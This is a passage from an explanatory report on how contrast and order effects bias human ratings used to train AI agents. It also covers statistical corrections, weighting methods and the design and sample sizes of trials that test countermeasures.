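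Nobody knows the true quality of most behaviour that needs human raters. *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments* (Mozer, Link and Pashler, 2011) therefore presents a version that doesn't require true values. It estimates people's impressions and the effect of earlier judgements together. In tests on the gap between two dots, the appeal of films based on their advertisements, and the morality of actions, its estimates were closer to people's impressions than the raw ratings were. Film and moral judgements are more like the work of rating AI systems than dot judgements are, but no published study appears to have applied either method to feedback for training an agent.

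### Correcting ranks instead of scores

Another approach is to work out what a score meant at the time the rater gave it. A rater who has seen only one item has nothing to compare it with, and may choose a middling score to leave room for better and worse ones. Wang and Pananjady model a rater who scores each item by its rank among those seen so far:

score of item t = r / (t + 1) + noise

Here r is the item's rank from the bottom among the first t items. Suppose a rater judges the sizes of five circles, and the smallest comes first and the second smallest comes last. Without noise, the scores would be:

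| Position | Rank among all five | Rank among those seen so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

The last circle is bigger than the first but gets a lower score. To correct this, the researchers' algorithm builds a ranking one item at a time. For each score, it finds the rank that best fits the formula and inserts the item there. The last score, 0.33, equals 2/6, so the algorithm correctly places the last circle second from the bottom, just above the first.

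When 50 people rated circles in this order, 25 correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was bigger than the first. But 16 of those 25 had given scores that didn't match this memory, because they had committed to a score for the first circle before seeing the rest.

In another experiment, people had to say where each circle ranked among all ten. They gave the same five large circles an average of 8.99 out of 10 after five small ones, and 6.78 after five large ones. The correct averages were 8 and 5.5, so most of the difference was correct rather than a contrast effect. Both groups scored the circles about a point too high. The experiment shows that people adjust to the items they have seen, as the instructions asked them to, but it provides little evidence about people who are trying to rate absolute quality.

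Under this formula, an agent that is improving steadily would eventually seem to have stopped. If every clip is better than all the earlier ones, each new clip ranks first, and the scores run 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and so on. By the tenth clip the score is 0.91, and the eleventh raises it only to 0.92.

Wang and Pananjady proved that if items come in random order and raters follow their model with errors of limited size, the algorithm's average ranking error is about as small as any method could achieve. Real raters followed the model less closely. When 240 people saw five circles in every possible order, the raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm often overcorrected.

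To prevent this, a developer can set the algorithm to assume the rater had seen some number of items before the session. The larger this number, the smaller the correction, because one more item hardly changes an experienced rater's standard. With a suitable number, the corrected scores beat the raw scores in the two experiments that deliberately presented items in misleading orders.

Choosing the number is the hard part. Wang and Pananjady suggest estimating it from tasks with known answers, or adjusting it until two raters who saw the same sequence agree after correction. The second method is risky for contrast effects because two raters who share a bias and see the same sequence will agree before any correction, so their agreement doesn't show how much to correct.

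Their model also differs from the simple contrast model in where mistakes happen. In theirs, a rater orders neighbouring items correctly, apart from noise, but can misorder items that are far apart. With a contrast effect, a clip of quality 8.5 can score lower than the clip of quality 8 just before it. A correction designed for one pattern may not fix the other.

Wang and Pananjady suggest using their algorithm to flag cases for a second look, such as a job candidate whose corrected rank differs from the original. They advise against replacing the raw scores with its results. A second look is easy to arrange for recorded clips, since new raters can watch a flagged clip after a different one. The algorithm produces only a ranking. That is enough to choose between versions of an agent, or for a method such as R4 that learns from order, but not for training that needs the size of the reward.

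### Separating strict raters from weak items

Z-scores fail when raters see items of different quality because they treat a low average as a sign of a strict rater. Rasch models, which psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires, estimate the raters and the items together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study AI models that judge hate speech. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

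log(chance of higher answer / chance of lower answer) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on a particular question, and α is the rater's severity. In this study, a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. The last term, τ, is the extra threshold for moving up to the higher answer.

The model can compare raters who scored mostly different items if they share some. Suppose one rater scores clips of quality 1, 2 and 3, and a second rater, who is one point stricter, scores clips of quality 7, 8 and 9. Both then score a clip of quality 5, and the first gives it a 5 while the second gives it a 4. The developer can use the shared clip to measure the one-point difference in severity and correct for it without erasing the difference in quality between the two sets.

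Contrast can distort this link. If c = 0.3 and the shared clip comes last, the first rater scores it 5.6 after a clip of quality 3, and the stricter rater scores it 2.8 after a clip of quality 9. The gap is now 2.8 points, and a model with no term for the previous clip would treat all of it as severity and raise the stricter rater's scores by 1.8 points too much. Shared items therefore need to follow items of similar quality, or appear in a different random place for each rater.

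Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine AI models with a scale built from the judgements of 11,143 people. All nine were more inclined than the median person to call comments hateful. They also reversed the order of the ten questions about each comment and re-estimated each model's severity. Four of the nine became significantly more severe. The largest change was in GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

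This is an order effect between questions about one comment, and the study didn't test whether one comment affected the rating of the next. But the same check would work for contrast. A researcher could estimate each rater's severity once from the ratings that followed good items and once from those that followed bad items. A rater who shows contrast would look stricter after good items.

In the Rasch tradition that Sachdeva and Boudol describe, data that don't fit the model indicate a problem with the raters or the questions, and changing the model to fit the data defeats its purpose. On that view, a contrast effect is a reason to collect better ratings. A developer who can't collect more ratings might prefer to add a term for the previous item to the model and accept a less principled scale.

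### Giving doubtful judgements less weight

A developer who suspects that some judgements are biased, but doesn't know by how much, can make them count for less. For choices between two options, a common method adds a reliability parameter, β, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

With β = 0.5, a one-point lead gives A a 62% chance of winning instead of the usual 73%. With β = 0, A's chance is 50% whatever its lead, so the reward model learns nothing from the rater's choice. Liu and colleagues list several studies that use a parameter like β to represent each rater's reliability or expertise.

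*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving less weight to inconsistent raters and to items whose answers change with the wording of the question. Developers could also exclude such judgements, but this may discard useful information and works best when the problem lies with a few identifiable raters or items. Contrast, however, can affect any rater and any item, depending on what the rater saw beforehand.

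A consistency check could also miss a contrast effect. A rater with a strong contrast effect may give identical answers when shown the same items twice in the same order. If the order changes, the rater looks unreliable and their scores count for less, even though a correction could have recovered most of the information in them.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each judgement its own weight. An AI judge estimated the probability, D, that a person's choice reflected a cognitive bias, such as ignoring the size of a sample. The weight was then

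β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(h − D))

Here h is the probability of bias at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. For example, if h = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a weight of about 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets about 0.05.

The researchers tested this on a large set of questions about 29 biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and in the main experiment three quarters of the training judgements favoured the biased answer. A language model trained with the new weights chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with every judgement weighted equally.

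Equal weights failed because they don't change which answer has the majority. If three people choose the biased answer and one chooses the sound one, the biased answer has 75% of the total weight whether every choice counts fully or half. If the biased choices have a weight of 0.1 each and the sound choice has 0.9, the sound answer has 75%.

The method therefore depends on how well the judge can spot the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the new weights improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with equal weights. For the four biases that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers generated the biased choices themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would recognise bias in real people's choices.

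Horter and colleagues gave the judge the question, the possible answers and the person's choice, which are enough to reveal a statistical fallacy. To detect a contrast effect, the judge would also need to see the previous item, because nothing in a good reply shows that the rater had just read a terrible one.

With a record of the order, a developer may not need a judge. Scores that follow an average item contain little contrast, and scores that follow a very good or very bad item contain the most. If the rater's other noise has a variance of σ², a natural weight for each score is

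1 / (σ² + c² × (quality of previous item − m)²)

With σ = 1, c = 0.3 and m = 5, a score has a weight of 1 if it follows a clip of quality 5 and about 0.41 if it follows a clip of quality 9 or 1. The formula squares c, so the weights are the same for contrast and assimilation, and a developer can use them without knowing the direction of the effect. The weights can't restore the right order if one kind of behaviour always follows excellent clips, because contrast makes all of its scores too low and reducing their weight doesn't raise them.

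## What experiment would show that a countermeasure works?

To test a countermeasure, researchers need to vary two things at random: whether raters see a weak or a strong example first, and whether they work with the countermeasure or in the usual way. Everyone then rates the same target. If the countermeasure works, the example makes less difference to the raters who use it. This is a factorial trial, which tests every combination of two or more factors. With invented ratings on a five-point scale, the results might be:

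| | Average after weak example | Average after strong example | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 3.30 | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| Countermeasure | 3.20 | 2.95 | 0.25 |

D is the target's average rating after the weak example minus its average rating after the strong one. A positive D indicates a contrast effect, and a negative D indicates assimilation. Here the countermeasure has halved the bias. Every rater sees the target second, so a general tendency to rate second items higher does not affect D.

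The experiment can model its examples and target on the Atari trials by Ramesh and colleagues, where the game score measures quality without relying on raters. The target should be near the middle of the scale so ratings can move up or down.

Researchers should test whether people understand the task, and exclude those who don't, before assigning the rest to groups. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people after assignment and replaced each with someone new, who saw the same set of clips. This kept the clips identical across groups, but the people in them could still differ if the training affected who failed the test. In a trial of rater training, the usual-practice group should spend as long getting to know the task as the trained group does, or familiarity alone could explain the result.

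### Less bias or flatter scores?

A countermeasure could shrink D simply by making raters give everything a similar score. To detect this, raters also score a good item and a bad item of known quality, each straight after the same middling clip. If G is the gap between those two ratings, D/G shows how large the bias is compared with a real difference in quality:

| | D | G | D/G |
|---|---|---|---|
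| Usual practice | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Countermeasure that flattens scores | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Countermeasure that reduces contrast | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.125 |

In the rating model, D/G equals c if the strong and weak examples are as far apart in quality as the good and bad items. The ratio is unreliable when G is close to zero, but in that case raters can't tell good items from bad ones, so the countermeasure has failed anyway.

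### Fitting the trial to the countermeasure

This design works for testing rater training and reference clips, but not shuffling, because it fixes what raters see before the target. To test shuffling, researchers should compare the accuracy of the average scores from shuffled and unshuffled sessions.

Researchers can test a score correction without extra raters by applying it to the usual-practice ratings and measuring how far D falls. They must estimate c from different ratings, because a correction fitted to the trial's own data could bring D to zero there but fail on other data.

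For comparisons, raters can choose between the target and a fixed reference clip. D is then a difference between percentages, which depends partly on how popular the target is. Suppose the examples shift the log-odds of choosing the target by one point. If raters choose it about half the time, the percentage moves from 38% to 62%. If they choose it about 90% of the time, the same shift moves it only from 85% to 94%. A countermeasure that only made the target more popular would therefore seem to reduce the bias, so researchers should compare log-odds instead.

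The choice of scale also mattered in Li and Ding's simulations of two equally good groups, one more varied than the other. A significance test on average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference 18% of the time with 30 random orders and 55% with 150. A test based on log-odds did so about 5% of the time.

### How many raters?

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With a 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups to detect D is

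n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / D²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. In the Atari trials, it ranged from 0.37 to 1.13 for the first videos, so 0.9 is a fairly cautious assumption. With that value, researchers need about 51 people per group, or 102 in all, to detect a D of 0.5.

Showing that a countermeasure halves the bias takes about 407 people in each of four groups, or 1,628 in all. The total is 16 times as large for two reasons:

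- The effect is half the size. Researchers are looking for a change in D of 0.25, not a D of 0.5, and halving an effect quadruples the sample.
- The estimate is noisier. It subtracts one D from another, so it contains the random error of four averages instead of two. That doubles the number of people needed per group, and there are twice as many groups.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) reaches the same figure by this reasoning. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when a countermeasure changes the effect of the example. The trial would need about 102 people per group if the countermeasure removed the bias completely, but more than 1,600 per group if it removed only a quarter of the bias.

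Trials are often far too small to detect an interaction, such as a countermeasure reducing the bias. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 psychology studies and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. With 36 people per group, about as many as in the Atari trials, researchers would detect a halving of the bias only about 13% of the time.

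Small trials also make researchers more likely to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't, a common mistake that the research-methods blog Data Colada describes. They have to test the difference between the effects directly. Suppose there are 51 people per group, and D is 0.5 under usual practice (p = 0.005) and 0.3 with the countermeasure (p = 0.09). The difference of 0.2 has a p value of about 0.43, so it could easily be chance, even though the countermeasure seems to have worked.

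### Getting more from each rater

A repeated-measures design needs far fewer raters. Each rater scores one target after a weak example and an equally good target after a strong one. Researchers subtract the second score from the first, which cancels out the rater's overall severity and removes much of the noise. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs about 204 people with the countermeasure and 204 without it, a quarter of the original total.

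If each person rated eight such pairs, about 49 people in each of the two groups could be enough, assuming the true size of the contrast effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Because of this variation, the trial would need at least about 23 people per group, however many pairs each one rated.

However, the longer session may make D smaller than it is after a single example, because a rater who has watched 16 examples knows the full range of play. Such a session may be closer to real rating work, but researchers shouldn't assume D will still be 0.5 when they choose the sample size.

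In a crossover trial, each rater works both with and without the countermeasure. The results can mislead if the countermeasure's effects carry over. Suppose training permanently cuts D from 0.5 to 0.25. Raters who start with usual practice have a D of 0.5 and then 0.25, but raters who train first have 0.25 both times. The average for usual practice is then 0.375, so training seems to reduce D by only 0.125, half its real effect. Separate groups are therefore better for testing training. A crossover is better suited to testing a reference clip, because researchers can take the clip off the screen, although raters may still remember it.

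Whichever design they use, researchers must treat the person, not the rating, as the unit of analysis, because eight hundred ratings from ten people provide little evidence about how other people would respond.

### From better ratings to better agents

A smaller D/G doesn't guarantee a better agent. The countermeasure might make raters slower, noisier or wrong in some new way. Stronger evidence comes from measuring the later stages of training:

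| What to measure | What it would show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D/G | The previous item matters less | Ratings could be less accurate overall |
| How often ratings put items of known quality in the right order | Ratings are more accurate | The remaining errors could mislead the reward model |
| The reward model's accuracy on new items | The model has learned more about quality | The agent could find behaviour that the model overrates |
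| The true performance of trained agents | The countermeasure improves the final result | The result may not apply to other tasks |

Rating accuracy is easy to check against game scores, but chatbot replies have no such score. One option is to insert a factual error into a good reply, so that the original is clearly better. Another is to use a reward model to find easy comparisons. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) chose the two that a reward model was most certain about, each with a probability above 99.99%. Such easy comparisons can identify careless raters. They're poor tests for contrast, though, because a modest shift in judgment is unlikely to change an obvious answer, so the trial also needs some close calls.

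Researchers should train one reward model on each set of ratings and test both on the same new items. The test answers must not come from raters who saw items in the same biased order because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a biased model's scores will match equally biased test data.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows how to compare ways of collecting human judgements by training reward models on the results. The same annotators judged three similar sets of chatbot replies, with a different amount of help for each set. Models trained on each set beforehand had scores within 0.6 points of each other, so the sets were about equally useful. Giving annotators extra information about each comparison then improved the model's score by 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other language models, improved it by 3.2. The 1.1-point gain is less than twice the initial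 gap between the sets, so it's much weaker evidence than the 3.2-point gain.

Researchers should test the trained agent as well as people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people to judge by partial return improved their choices but made the learned behaviour worse. They divided each dataset into equal parts in ten random ways and learned a reward function from each part. They rescaled each resulting agent's true score so that random play scored 0 and the best possible play scored 1, and counted how often the score exceeded 0.9. They repeated this with parts of different sizes to see whether a result depended on the amount of data.

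Identical training runs can end very differently, so researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. But they can't learn from extra seeds how much the results depend on who gave the ratings. Suppose agents' scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds and 5 points between groups of raters. The average score from 20 runs has a standard error of about 5.5 points if every run uses the same group's ratings, but only about 3.2 points if the runs are split evenly among five groups' ratings, which takes no extra computing.

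The comparison should also give both groups the same total rating time. If a reference clip slows raters from 60 clips an hour to 40, then 400 ratings with the clip should be compared with 600 without it. The extra 200 ratings might help the agent more than reducing contrast effects does.

### Why agreement isn't enough

Higher agreement among raters doesn't show that a countermeasure works, because raters can share a bias. If a countermeasure led everyone to give every item a 3, agreement would be perfect, but the ratings would contain no information. Riley and colleagues' stable ranking probability, which measures whether a ranking repeats, has a similar limit, because a wrong ranking can also repeat.

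A smoother spread of scores is even weaker evidence, because a histogram shows how many clips got each score but not which ones. Developers could shuffle the scores among the clips at random without changing the histogram.

### Looking for contrast in existing logs

Before paying for a trial, a developer can look for contrast in ratings that people have already given. The log must show the order in which each rater saw the items, and the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from that rater, such as a game score or the average from people who saw the items in other orders. A suitable regression is

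y_t = b₀ + b₁q_t + b₂q_{t−1} + b₃(y_{t−1} − q_{t−1}) + b₄t + noise

The coefficient b₂ measures how the previous item's quality affects the current rating, so it estimates −c. Each rater should have a separate b₀, because some raters are more severe than others. The b₃ and b₄ terms account for the rater's error on the previous item and steady drift over the session, respectively.

An analysis can give very different results if it uses the rater's previous answer instead of the previous item's quality. *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences*, a study of perceptual judgements, tested 29 people both ways. When the analysis used their previous choices, 10 people showed assimilation, seven showed contrast and 12 showed neither. When it used the previous item, only two showed a significant effect.

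An audit can find contrast that isn't there if the items weren't shown in random order. In *Does stimulus order affect central tendency and serial dependence* (2026), Willemsen, Oostwoud Wijdenes and colleagues moved 24 people sideways on a sled in the dark and asked them to steer back the same distance. Each person experienced the same set of distances in a shuffled order and in an order that changed gradually. A simple regression of people's errors on the previous distance showed assimilation in the shuffled order (a slope of 0.07) and contrast in the gradual one (−0.23).

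The apparent contrast arose because people tended to overestimate short distances and underestimate long ones. In the gradual order, a long distance usually followed another long one, so underestimates tended to follow long distances, as they would with a contrast effect. When the researchers added the current distance and the previous error to the regression, both orders showed assimilation, with an average slope of 0.19. They also simulated people who moved every answer halfway towards the middle and ignored the previous item. For these simulated people in the gradual order, the simple regression gave a slope of −0.48, and the fuller one gave −0.01.

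Raters who avoid the ends of a scale could produce the same false contrast when they score an agent's clips in training order. Including q_t in the regression guards against this, unless the agent improves at a perfectly steady rate.

Temkit's tests of AI raters give a simpler example of how the order of items can mislead. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, starting with those that clearly deserved a "yes" and ending with those that clearly deserved a "no". The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit describes this as growing bias, but the share would have risen anyway because the later items were more deserving of a "no". Overall, the answers didn't differ significantly from those the models gave when they judged each item alone.

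If an agent improves during a session while the rater grows stricter for some other reason, low ratings will tend to follow good clips even without a contrast effect. The b₄ term removes this drift if it is steady. If the rater becomes stricter suddenly, perhaps after a break, developers should separately analyse the parts of the session before and after the change.

Developers may also want to know how far back the effect reaches, for example to decide how many neutral clips to put between targets. One way to estimate this is to add earlier items to the regression. *Auditory Rate Perception Displays a Positive Serial Dependence* did this for each of 17 people and averaged the coefficients, which were 0.079 for the previous item, 0.038 for the item two back and close to zero for the item three back.

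However, the coefficients for older items may be too large. If an item affects the next rating, and that rating affects the one after it, the first item can seem to affect the third rating directly. Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026), in *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, simulated people who were influenced only by their previous response. The usual analysis still found an effect from two items back in up to 65% of runs. Removing the influence of the previous response first reduced this to 8% or less, and didn't hide real effects from two items back.

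*Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness* (Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka, 2026) reports this problem in human data. In the experiment, 83 people reproduced the tilt of striped patterns. The pattern two places back seemed to pull answers towards it by 3.81 degrees, more than the 2.73 degrees for the previous pattern. After correction, the figure for two places back fell to 2.12 degrees. The researchers did not correct the figure for the previous pattern, because that pattern and the response to it are so closely related that the correction would remove part of the real effect.

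Both papers studied assimilation in simple visual tasks, but the same chain could occur when people rate agents. This matters when choosing neutral clips, because an earlier item could influence the neutral clip's rating and, through it, the next rating. Leaving the neutral clip unrated might break the chain.

To judge whether an estimate could be due to chance, developers can follow Li and Ding and repeatedly resample whole sessions from the log. Resampling individual ratings would wrongly treat them as independent. The log also needs enough sessions to limit false positives. In one of Li and Ding's simulations, a model with the right structure wrongly found a difference between two equal groups about 25% of the time with 30 sessions and 6.5% of the time with 150.

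### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Researchers should publish their criteria before collecting ratings, or they may be tempted to choose whichever measure improved. With 407 people per group, the estimated reduction in D has a margin of error of about 0.175 points either way. If the aim is to halve a D of 0.5, the possible results include:

| Estimated reduction in D | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
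|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 to 0.425 | The countermeasure reduces the bias |
| 0.12 | −0.055 to 0.295 | Unclear, since both no effect and a halving are plausible |
| 0.05 | −0.125 to 0.225 | Failure, since a halving is implausible |
| −0.25 | −0.425 to −0.075 | Harm, since the bias has grown |

Researchers should also count a countermeasure as harmful if D ends up further from zero than it began, in either direction. For example, if D goes from 0.5 to −0.6, it has fallen by 1.1 points, but the countermeasure has replaced contrast with a slightly larger assimilation effect.

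Showing that a countermeasure has removed the bias requires an equivalence test. A D that doesn't differ significantly from zero isn't enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real bias. Researchers first choose the largest bias that would be too small to matter, such as 0.15 points. They can claim success only if the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −0.15 and 0.15. Even if the true D is zero, 80% power requires about 617 people in each of the two countermeasure groups, or about 222 in each with a looser limit of 0.25 points.

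The criteria should also cover side effects. For example, researchers could reject a countermeasure if it reduces G by more than a tenth, or if agents trained with it perform worse than agents trained without it on ratings that cost the same to collect. A countermeasure that fails the second test isn't worth using to train those agents, even if it eliminates the contrast effect.
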